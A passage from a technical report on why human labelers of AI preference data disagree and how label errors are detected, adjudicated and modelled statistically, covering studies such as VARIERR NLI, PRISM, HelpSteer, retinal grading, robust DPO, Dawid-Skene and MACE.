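| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
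| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers, such as invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from personal preferences rather than labelers' mistakes, but they assigned the causes themselves, without asking the labelers. Preference is a plausible cause when the dispute is over two recipes written in the style of "Jabberwocky". But if a labeler clicks at random on a pair in which one answer is seven times longer than the other, a preference about length will seem to explain the disagreement.

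The list also has no category for labelers who misread the guidelines. Its last row covers errors in the answers, which some labelers may have missed and others may have thought unimportant. A dispute over length could involve a labeler breaking a rule if the guidelines say how long answers should be. The table is therefore better evidence of how the disputed answers differed than of how many labelers followed their instructions.

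Even the researchers often disagreed about what caused a dispute. When three of them classified 50 new disputes from each dataset, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the data, the task and the labelers. They also separate systematic sources, such as a labeler's moral values, from random ones, such as a slip. This second distinction matters more for deciding what to do about a dispute, because extra labels average out only the random sources. A single set of labels rarely shows whether the source is systematic or random, so some researchers have asked the labelers to judge again.

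### Asking labelers to check their own labels

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had labelers review their own reasons for their labels. The task was natural language inference, in which a labeler reads a short text and decides whether a second statement is true, false or undetermined given the text. The researchers took 500 items from a collection of items on which earlier labelers had disagreed.

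The first author and three master's students in computational linguistics labeled all 500 items. They could choose more than one label per item but had to explain each in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, each of them saw all the explained labels for every item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still approves of their own explanation.

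In one item, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. Two labelers chose "undetermined" because the text gives no maximum price, and both stood by that label. One chose "true", but later rejected that label, and so did everyone else. Another chose "false" because the text mentions cents, and also withdrew the label later, although two colleagues found the explanation acceptable. The item therefore has one valid label and two errors.

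The four labelers gave 878 different labels across the 500 items, counting each label once per item even if several labelers chose it. By this test, 129 of these labels (14.7%) were errors. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the disagreement remained after labelers withdrew the labels they no longer believed. These items were selected for being contentious, so the error rate on ordinary items could be quite different.

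Most unpopular labels were not errors. The researchers used votes from 100 crowdworkers on the same items to rank the 878 labels from least to most popular. Only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors, compared with about 15 in a random pick of 100. The other 65 were minority labels that at least one labeler who had chosen them still defended. Ranking labels by whether the other labelers approved of the explanations given for them worked better, with 47 errors among the 100 most suspect labels. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46.

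This method catches slips and hasty reasoning, but it is less likely to catch a labeler who has misunderstood the instructions, because that person can apply the same misunderstanding in both rounds. The two students who marked every unmentioned restaurant category as neutral might well have approved their own labels a month later. Some labelers may also have withdrawn a defensible label after reading a colleague's more persuasive explanation. The procedure is also time-consuming. Each labeler spent about 41 hours on it, which comes to roughly 20 minutes of work per item.

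### Labelers who contradict themselves

A cheaper approach is to look for people whose answers change when they are asked the same question again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow it from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Apparently they had no opinion and produced one because they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels are produced the same way, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine labels.

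They propose four tests of whether a labeler is consistent:

- over time, on the same item
- across different wordings of the same request
- when the order of presentation changes
- across different items that involve the same value

They applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to the person having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to problems such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either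 balanced or evasive.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts equivalent despite their different wording. People rated the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

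The reactor ratings are hard to defend. In other cases, the labeler may have noticed a real difference. One labeler gave 93 to a question about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and 12 to a request from someone studying security testing for detailed steps. The researchers treat these as the same technical question, but a stated purpose and a request for detailed steps could each affect how harmful a request seems. There were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which were equivalent.

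Labelers often contradict themselves elsewhere too. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which labelers gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But a consistent labeler can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all these consistency tests, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

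### Does removing inconsistent labelers correct the data?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent labelers from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If those labelers were guessing, the new verdicts are better. But this result depends on a different, weaker measure of consistency than the one used to detect the "Hi there!" ratings.

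The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they then calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings

A value near 1 means that the labeler's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. A labeler who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm has zero variance on that theme and counts as perfectly consistent. Another who gives 10 to a parent asking about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods may be scored as highly inconsistent without having contradicted themselves.

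Labelers who were less consistent by this measure also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Across all labelers, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. It could also mean that people who distinguish between prompts on the same theme find fewer of them harmful than people who judge the whole theme harmful.

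To see how much the choice of labelers matters, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five and took a majority vote on each prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the labelers, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Because leaving out the more consistent, supposedly better labelers also changed verdicts, a change alone does not show that the data improved.

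On this evidence, removing inconsistent raters is more likely to introduce a bias than to correct one, at least if the aim is to learn what the public thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter would probably not exclude a recognizable social group. It would still remove a disproportionate number of people with permissive views. A developer that wants labels to extend its own judgment could label some prompts itself and check which half comes closer. The researchers did not make that comparison, and they leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. The case for discarding ratings is much stronger when someone has given the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.

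### Four ways to settle a dispute

Suppose four labelers compare two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and give −3, 1, 1 and 2. The labeler who gave −3 had looked up a date in the second answer and found it was wrong. The other three didn't check it.

A majority vote picks the second answer, three to one. Dropping the outlier also picks the second answer, because without the −3 the other three scores average 1.33, which rounds to "slightly better". An expert tie-break doesn't apply, because there is no tie. If the rules send every dispute to an expert, the expert may find the false date, but only by checking it. In a discussion, the dissenting labeler can tell the others about the date, and they can look it up.

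If the labeler who gave −3 had just mixed up the two answers, a vote would give the right result without taking up four people's time in a discussion. If the labelers instead disagreed about whether a friendly tone suits the question, they may reach agreement through discussion even though none of them was wrong. They will then have made a new rule, which the developer should add to the guidelines so that other labelers can follow it.

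Researchers mostly settle disputed labels by majority vote or don't explain how they settled them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* examined publications that introduced text datasets. Of those where adjudication applied, 34% reported a majority vote, 14% had someone review the labels manually, and 8% had additional workers or experts break ties. Only two publications used a statistical model that weights labelers by their estimated reliability. The method was unclear or missing in 46%. The sample came from leading conferences and popular datasets, so practice elsewhere is probably worse.

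The survey recommends finding out why labelers disagree before filtering anything, and improving the guidelines rather than discarding difficult items. It also recommends publishing the individual labels alongside the final ones, which would at least let others re-examine disputed labels.

### What discussion found in eye scans

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on adjudication, because doctors often disagree about images and a missed case can leave a patient blind. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared voting with discussion as ways to settle disagreements. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached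 a consensus.

The consensus differed from the specialists' own majority vote on 113 photographs (6.2%). It was more severe on 97 of them and milder on 16. The vote had missed 25 of the 210 cases (11.9%) that the consensus judged to be moderate or worse. The kappa between the vote and the consensus was still 0.91, which most projects would consider high, partly because four out of five photographs showed no disease and were easy to agree on.

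The specialists had disagreed partly because dust on a lens can look like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and the same speck can mislead a doctor on many photographs. The grading scale also left some cases unclear, such as how to grade an image with numerous hemorrhages. The specialists resolved many of their initial disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. Those disagreements came from gaps in the guidelines, which a vote would have filled differently from one photograph to the next.

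For a related condition, swelling at the center of the retina, the specialists were supposed to refer patients with certain deposits within one optic disc diameter of the center. Discussion during adjudication also revealed that some of them had been using two diameters, and they reassessed all the photographs this could affect. The researchers had used the two-diameter rule for a different set of photographs, so the specialists may have applied it to this set by mistake. If two of the three had made this mistake, labels decided by majority vote would have followed the wrong rule.

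The design of the comparison favors discussion, because Krause and colleagues measured the vote against the consensus of the same three people and had no independent test of who was right. A confident specialist could have talked the other two into a mistake, which would then have been counted as the correct answer. Still, the specialists could verify missed lesions and a misapplied distance by looking again, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

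It is less clear what discussion would achieve for preference labels. Labelers can recheck a false date or a broken instruction, as the specialists did with a lesion, but rechecking can't establish whether a 53-word answer about necklaces is better than a 356-word one.

Other eye studies turn to discussion or experts only when graders disagree. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study in Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and a consultant with at least 14 years' experience decided whenever they were not unanimous. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, a Polish study, adjudicated only the 28 of 670 eyes to which all three specialists gave different grades.

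The Polish specialists were unanimous on 385 eyes, and 98% of those had no disease. They disagreed about severity for 34 of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. A researcher who kept only the unanimous cases would have had a consistent dataset with only about eight diseased eyes.

### Why filtered labels agree so well

NVIDIA's preference datasets use a milder version of that filter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps only the three scores that agree most for each pair of answers, and discards the pair if those three are more than two points apart or if any labeler said that neither answer was valid. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the remaining data. Weighted kappa penalizes a gap between −3 and 3 much more than a gap between 1 and 2.

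Keeping the scores that agree most raises agreement regardless of how good the labelers were. If five people choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three will choose the same answer. If the researchers keep only those three labels, the remaining labels agree perfectly and kappa is 1, even though the labels are random. The effect is weaker, but still present, with a six-point scale or fewer labelers.

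*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows how large the effect can be in real data, because its researchers published kappa at each stage:

| Stage of filtering | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- |
| All labels | 0.489 |
| Three most similar labels per pair, without pairs that still differed by more than two points | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

No labeler changed their mind between the first row and the last. The final step also removed some pairs for which most labelers preferred the same answer. If two people slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the scores are −1, −1 and 1. Their average rounds to zero, so *HelpSteer2-Preference* excludes the pair from training, although a majority vote would have chosen the first answer.

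The agreement figures for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores are harder to interpret because they don't separate better labeling from stricter selection. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. The researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, which may have helped labelers follow them. But they also called in two more labelers when the first three disagreed strongly, kept the three most similar scores, and removed labelers who often disagreed with others. About half of all the labels were left out of the final dataset.

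Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded disagreements and report a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with all its labels and 0.268 for MultiPref. The difference between 0.389 and HelpSteer3's 0.890 cannot all be attributed to filtering, because the first figure describes preferences inferred from separate helpfulness scores, the second describes direct comparisons, and the two datasets have different prompts and labelers. The rise from 0.489 to 0.878 is a fairer comparison because the task, the people and the original pool of answers stayed the same.

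A developer may still reasonably prefer a smaller, filtered dataset. To find out whether the labels on the surviving pairs are reliable, it could give those pairs to new labelers, keep all their answers, and measure how often they match the final label. It would also need to look at the discarded pairs. The HelpSteer3 researchers say a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that labelers missed something important. They discard the pair in both cases, although in the second case one of the labelers may have had the right answer.

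## How can labeler error be modelled mathematically?

A developer that can't recheck every label can still estimate how often labels are wrong and account for those errors in training. This requires a formula for the probability that a recorded label is wrong. The simplest formula gives every label the same probability of error. More realistic ones let the probability vary with the correct label, the labeler or the item. Errors that labelers share are the hardest to model.

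All these formulas assume that each item has one right label, so if labelers are supposed to give their own views, the formulas will treat some honest opinions as mistakes.

### One flip rate for every label

In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan start from the assumption that errors reverse each preference label with the same probability, ε, no matter who is judging or what the answers contain. They call ε the flip rate.

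Let Δ be the margin between two answers, r(A) − r(B). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler who makes no errors prefers A with probability σ(Δ). The record can then show a preference for A in two ways. Either the labeler's real judgment was A and no error reversed it, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or the real judgment was B and an error did reverse it, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). Adding the two gives:

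P(observed A preferred) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

With a flip rate of 20% and a true margin of 2, the probability that A is labelled the winner falls from 0.88 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.73. A reward model fitted to 0.73 without correction will estimate the margin as ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A still wins more often than B, as it does at any flip rate below 50%, so the model still ranks them in the right order.

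Large margins shrink more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, no answer can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, so the fitted margin can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. A true margin of 5 becomes 1.36, while a true margin of 2 becomes 0.99. The reward model would still rank a far better answer first, but would score it only a little higher than a moderately better one.

This model describes random clicking exactly. If 40% of labels come from people who click at random and the rest from people who make no errors, the probability of a recorded preference for A is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6σ(Δ), which is the formula above with ε = 0.2. The model describes a misread rule poorly, because misreading a rule causes errors only on the items where that rule matters.

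The flip rate is also hard to measure. A recorded preference of 73% could come from a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, or from a margin of 1 and no errors. Pairs in which one answer is plainly better are more informative, because error-free labelers would almost always agree on them, though someone has to decide which pairs those are. If labelers pick the better answer in these pairs only 80% of the time, the flip rate is probably close to 20%.

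### Correcting the training penalty

A developer that knows the flip rate can change the penalty used in training so that the errors cancel on average:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, where the reward model scored A one point above B, the ordinary penalty was 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for one favoring B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If A is the right label, labelers will record A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or about 0.31, the same as the ordinary penalty for the right label.

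Chowdhury and colleagues built this correction into direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, and called the result robust DPO. They show the correction also works for reward models.

The correction doesn't identify any wrong labels. A flipped label still pushes the model in the wrong direction, and harder than under the ordinary penalty. The method relies on the right labels outweighing the wrong ones, so at a flip rate of ε it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as with clean labels. That is about 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as much at 40%.

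An older method, conservative DPO, adds the penalty for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This keeps the model from becoming too confident, but it further shrinks margins that labeling errors have already reduced. In the example with a true margin of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, the errors reduce the fitted margin to about 1, and conservative DPO reduces it to 0.56.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 pairs of film reviews written by a small language model. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and the researchers flipped 40% of them at random. The classifier gave reviews from robust DPO an average score of 0.99, the same as for ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. With flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. This shows that the correction works when labels are flipped at random, as it assumes, but real labelers'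 errors may not be spread so evenly.

### Different rates for different labels

Labelers may miss harmful answers more often than they wrongly flag harmless ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) allow for this by giving each true category its own error rate. They assume that errors on different items are independent and that the two rates add up to less than 100%. In their proofs, they also assume that the developer knows both rates.

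Suppose 10% of answers are harmful, and labelers miss 30% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. They then correctly flag 7% of all answers and wrongly flag 4.5%. About 39% of the flagged answers are therefore harmless, even though labelers wrongly flag only a small share of harmless answers.

Unequal rates can also reverse a majority verdict, which a single flip rate below 50% can't do. Consider a borderline answer that error-free labelers would call harmful 60% of the time. With these error rates, the share falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%, and the majority now calls the answer harmless. Natarajan and colleagues show that a developer can fix this by moving the cutoff. Here, it should treat an answer as harmful once 37.5% of labelers flag it. The alternative is to correct the penalty, writing ρ(y) for the flip rate of items whose right label is y:

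corrected penalty for label y = [(1 − ρ(other)) × penalty for y − ρ(y) × penalty for the other label] / (1 − ρ(y) − ρ(other))

When the two rates are equal, this becomes the formula used in robust DPO.

Preference labels rarely need two rates, because the two categories are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", and which answer comes first is arbitrary. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that unequal rates for such labels reduce to a single rate. Suppose labelers make a mistake 30% of the time when the first answer is better and 10% of the time when the second is. If the developer shows the answers in random order, the average flip rate is 20% for every pair. A habit of favoring the answer read last, which NVIDIA's researchers suspected in their labelers, then does no more harm than random mistakes. Random order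 doesn't correct a habit of favoring longer answers, because the longer answer keeps its advantage in either position.

### A table of errors for each labeler

The discussion so far has assumed that every labeler has the same error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), a paper about errors in patients' medical records, estimated separate rates for each person. Its model gives each labeler a table, now usually called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true category and a column for each possible label. Each cell holds the probability that the labeler gives that label to an item in that category.

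A confusion matrix can represent a misread rule. For the students who marked every unmentioned restaurant category as neutral, the "not mentioned" row would have nearly 100% under "neutral", while their other rows could look normal. A "neutral" label from one of these students would be weak evidence of a neutral opinion, but a "positive" label would still be good evidence of a positive one.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the model out in full. Let π(k) be the share of items in category k, and let θ_j(k, l) be the probability that labeler j gives label l to an item in that category. The probability of all the labels on one item is:

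P(labels) = Σ_k π(k) × Π_j θ_j(k, label from j)

The sum runs over the possible categories and the product over the labelers. Multiplying the labelers' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the right label, meaning that one labeler's mistake doesn't change the probability that another will make it too.

Using the tables can produce a different label from the majority vote. Suppose two labelers who are right 70% of the time call an answer harmless, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it harmful. If both categories are equally common, the weight for "harmful" is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.086, and the weight for "harmless" is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.025. The probability that the answer is harmful is therefore about 78%, even though two of the three labelers called it harmless.

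Developers usually don't know these accuracies in advance. They would need the right labels to estimate the accuracies, and they would need the accuracies to work out the right labels. Dawid and Skene got around this with expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between the two:

1. Start with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each labeler with the provisional labels to estimate the error tables.
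3. Use the tables to recalculate how likely each category is for each item, so that accurate labelers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem odd that this can work without an answer key, but patterns of agreement contain information about accuracy. Take three labelers with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, two equally common categories and independent errors. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree at a rate of a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). We can rewrite this as:

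2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three labelers form three pairs, which give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, solving the equations gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

The equations also have a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Labelers who were wrong that often would agree with each other exactly as often as those in the first solution. To choose between the solutions, the developer has to assume that labelers are usually right. Starting EM from a majority vote makes this assumption implicitly. Pullin and colleagues make it explicit with a prior equivalent to about eight earlier labels per category for each labeler, 60% of them correct.

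The prior also prevents extreme estimates when there is little data. Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Without the prior, someone who has labeled only five harmful answers, all correctly, would get an estimated accuracy of 100% on harmful answers. With the prior, and assuming we know the right labels, the estimate is (5 + 4.8)/(5 + 8), or about 75%.

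### Labelers who either know or guess

Error tables need a lot of data because a task with five categories requires 20 separate probabilities for each labeler. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) reduced that number to five by assuming that a labeler either gives the right label or isn't trying.

In MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), labeler j tries on a given item with probability θ_j, and always succeeds when trying. Otherwise, the labeler is "spamming" and picks a label from a personal set of habits, such as always choosing the first option or choosing at random. These habits are the same for every item and have nothing to do with the right label. The formula is:

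P(labeler j gives label l) = θ_j × (1 if l is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ_j) × (how often j picks l when spamming)

MACE's model of spamming fits the contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random, but not one who deliberately chooses the worst answer. A saboteur has to know the right label to avoid it, whereas MACE assumes that a spammer's answers don't depend on the right label. MACE can at best treat the saboteur as someone who never tries. A Dawid–Skene table can record that the saboteur is right only 5% of the time, and if there are only two options, such labels are very useful once reversed. MACE also has no good way to represent a careful person who misread one rule, because that person's mistakes depend on the right label.

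Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of crowdworker labels for which they also had expert answers. MACE recovered 93% of the correct labels on a task about whether one text implies another, compared with 90% for majority voting. It recovered 94% on a task about the order of events, compared with 93%, and both methods reached 99% on a task about word meanings. The gains were small because most of these crowdworkers were already accurate. MACE had a clearer advantage in estimating how reliable each labeler was. On the first task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with labelers' real accuracy, compared with 0.70 for each labeler's average kappa with the others. Some projects use such estimates to decide which labelers to remove.

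### Errors that depend on the item

People make more mistakes on some items than on others. Long answers are tiring to read, and a false date is easier to miss than a refusal. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give each item x its own error probability, ρ(x), and show what happens if the developer trains a reward model without a correction:

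average penalty on x = (1 − ρ(x)) × penalty against the right label + ρ(x) × penalty against wrong labels

When there are two possible labels, the wrong one is more likely than the right one if ρ(x), the probability of error on item x, exceeds 50%. An overall error rate of 10% could come from a 10% risk on every item, which preserves the order of every pair. It could also come from a 100% risk on one item in ten, and the reward model would then learn the wrong answer for all of those items.

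Pan and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to find labels that looked wrong in several public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer and 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF figure is probably not a good estimate of labeler error, because the 321,600 samples they counted appear to be single answers marked as chosen or rejected. If a crowdworker correctly chose the better of two bad answers, that choice could still look like a mistake.

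To estimate a separate error probability for every item, a developer has to guess which labels are likely to be wrong. One option is to ask labelers how much better the preferred response is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a method that treats a label of "significantly better" as 95% certain and one of "negligibly better" as 65% certain. They object that developers choose such numbers by intuition, and propose learning from the data how large a margin corresponds to each description. Neither method accounts for a labeler who confidently misreads a rule and so marks the wrong response "significantly better".

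Another option is to predict errors from properties of the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers' length, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the margin between the model's scores for them. A small statistical model uses these to estimate each pair's flip rate, the probability that its preference label is reversed. The paper's method, flipping-aware DPO, includes that rate in the formula for the observed preference and alternates between training the flip-rate model and the language model.

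Putting the flip rate inside the predicted probability has a very different effect from correcting the penalty afterward. Suppose a label says that A is better, but the model gives that only a 10% chance. The table shows how strongly the label would push the model toward A under each method, if the flip rate for the pair is 20%:

| Method | Strength of the push toward A |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.90 |
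| Conservative DPO | 0.70 |
| Robust DPO | 1.23 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.21 |

Robust DPO applies the same correction to every label, so it pushes the model hardest toward the labels that look most doubtful. Flipping-aware DPO gives those labels little weight and reverses any label whose estimated flip rate is above 50%.

The flipping-aware method models difficulty better than systematic bias, because all its measurements stay the same if the two answers swap places. For example, it uses the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer. It can therefore learn that labelers make more mistakes when lengths differ a lot, but not that they wrongly favor the longer answer.

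A newer method doesn't need to know what causes the errors. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1:

P(recorded label) = w × P(label is right) + (1 − w) × P(label is wrong)

A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, 0.5 gives it no influence, and 0 reverses it. With one free weight per label, the method could fit any dataset by treating every label that contradicts the model as an error, so it adds a penalty for lowering a weight. The weight stays at 1 unless the model contradicts the label so strongly that lowering the weight improves the fit by more than the penalty.

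When Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of labels at random, models trained this way beat a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels in 53% to 55% of comparisons. Robust DPO's win rate fell from 49% to 40% over the same range, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. The new method also won 53% of comparisons when the researchers flipped no labels, so undoing the flips can't be the whole explanation for its advantage. It lowered the weights of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones.

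Flipped labels are hard to detect partly because a single label contains very little information. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true margin Δ and that half of all labels were flipped would misjudge whether a given label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|). This probability is 12% for a margin of 2 and 38% for a margin of 0.5. It is higher for close pairs because labelers more often honestly choose the slightly worse answer, and that choice looks the same as a flipped label.

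Systematic errors cause more trouble. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between each method's learned preferences and the true ones. The angle was 0.59 for both ordinary and robust DPO and 0.57 for the new method, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on the correct labels. Robust DPO reduced the overall error, but only by correcting the size of the learned preferences, not their direction.

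Both flipping-aware and reliability-weighted DPO judge labels partly by what the model has already learned. If the model has learned a bias from the labels, the accurate labels look wrong. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives an example of the harm a mistaken error model can do. It flipped labels in HH-RLHF by answer length, so that the labels favoured shorter answers. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand label errors, did worse than ordinary DPO.

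### When labelers share a misreading

Extra labelers can outvote independent errors, but not a misreading that most of them share. Suppose labelers are right 80% of the time on most items. On the other 15%, they all tend to misread the guidelines in the same way, and are right only 20% of the time. A single labeler is then right 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% = 71% of the time. A vote of three is right 89.6% of the time on the ordinary items and 10.4% of the time on the misread ones, or about 78% overall. The last column shows what would happen if labelers who are right 71% of the time made their errors independently on every item:

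| Number of voters | Right, with a shared misreading | Right, with independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 9 | 84% | 91% |
| No limit | 85% | 100% |

Adding voters cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 85%. Extra voters correct the random errors on the ordinary items but make the vote less accurate on the misread ones, where it is right 20% of the time with one voter and 2% with nine.

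Disagreement between labelers also doesn't reveal which items were misread. Two labelers agree on an ordinary item with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and on a misread item with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%. A developer who sent the items with the most disagreement to an expert would be no more likely to pick a given misread item than a given ordinary one.

Pan and colleagues' method for training reward models would have a similar problem. It sets aside labels that conflict with those on similar items. This should catch isolated slips, but when people consistently misread a rule, similar items get the same wrong label, so there is no conflict to detect.

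Shared conditions can also make a dataset seem more precise than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who suggest that strain could shift labelers' preferences, use a standard formula from survey statistics. If labelers work in groups of n, and judgments within a group have a correlation of c, the equivalent number of independent labels is the total number of labels divided by 1 + (n − 1)c. With 1,000 people giving one label each, groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the data are equivalent to about 48 independent labels. The margin of error on a 50% preference rate would be about 14 percentage points instead of 3. The correlation is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for preference labels.

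Correlation and bias are separate problems. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, correlation makes the estimate less certain but doesn't change its average. In the earlier example about warm answers, the shift from 50% to 56% would be the same whether or not labelers' moods were correlated.

### What the labels alone can't show

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would pin it down. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, work out when labelers' error rates meet this standard. With two categories, a model in the style of Dawid and Skene has two error rates for each labeler plus the share of positive items, which makes 2R + 1 unknowns for R labelers. If everyone labels every item, the data contain 2^R − 1 independent facts:

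| Labelers per item | Unknowns | Independent facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Without further assumptions, at least three labelers per item are therefore needed, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one. Three are enough only if their errors are independent, and the labels from exactly three can't also be used to test for independence.

For example, three experienced readers checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The fitted model estimated that the second reader missed 36% of cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two, and also raised more false alarms. The second reader could have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that this reader could also have been using different criteria, or that the other two could have been making the same mistakes.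 If the other two shared a wrong criterion, the model would have counted the second reader's correct disagreements with them as errors.

With four or more labelers, a developer can use the additional agreement rates to check for some kinds of dependence between labelers' errors. For example, if half the labelers share a misreading, they will agree with each other on certain items more often than they would if their errors were independent. The developer can then tell that the labelers are split into two groups, but not which group is right.

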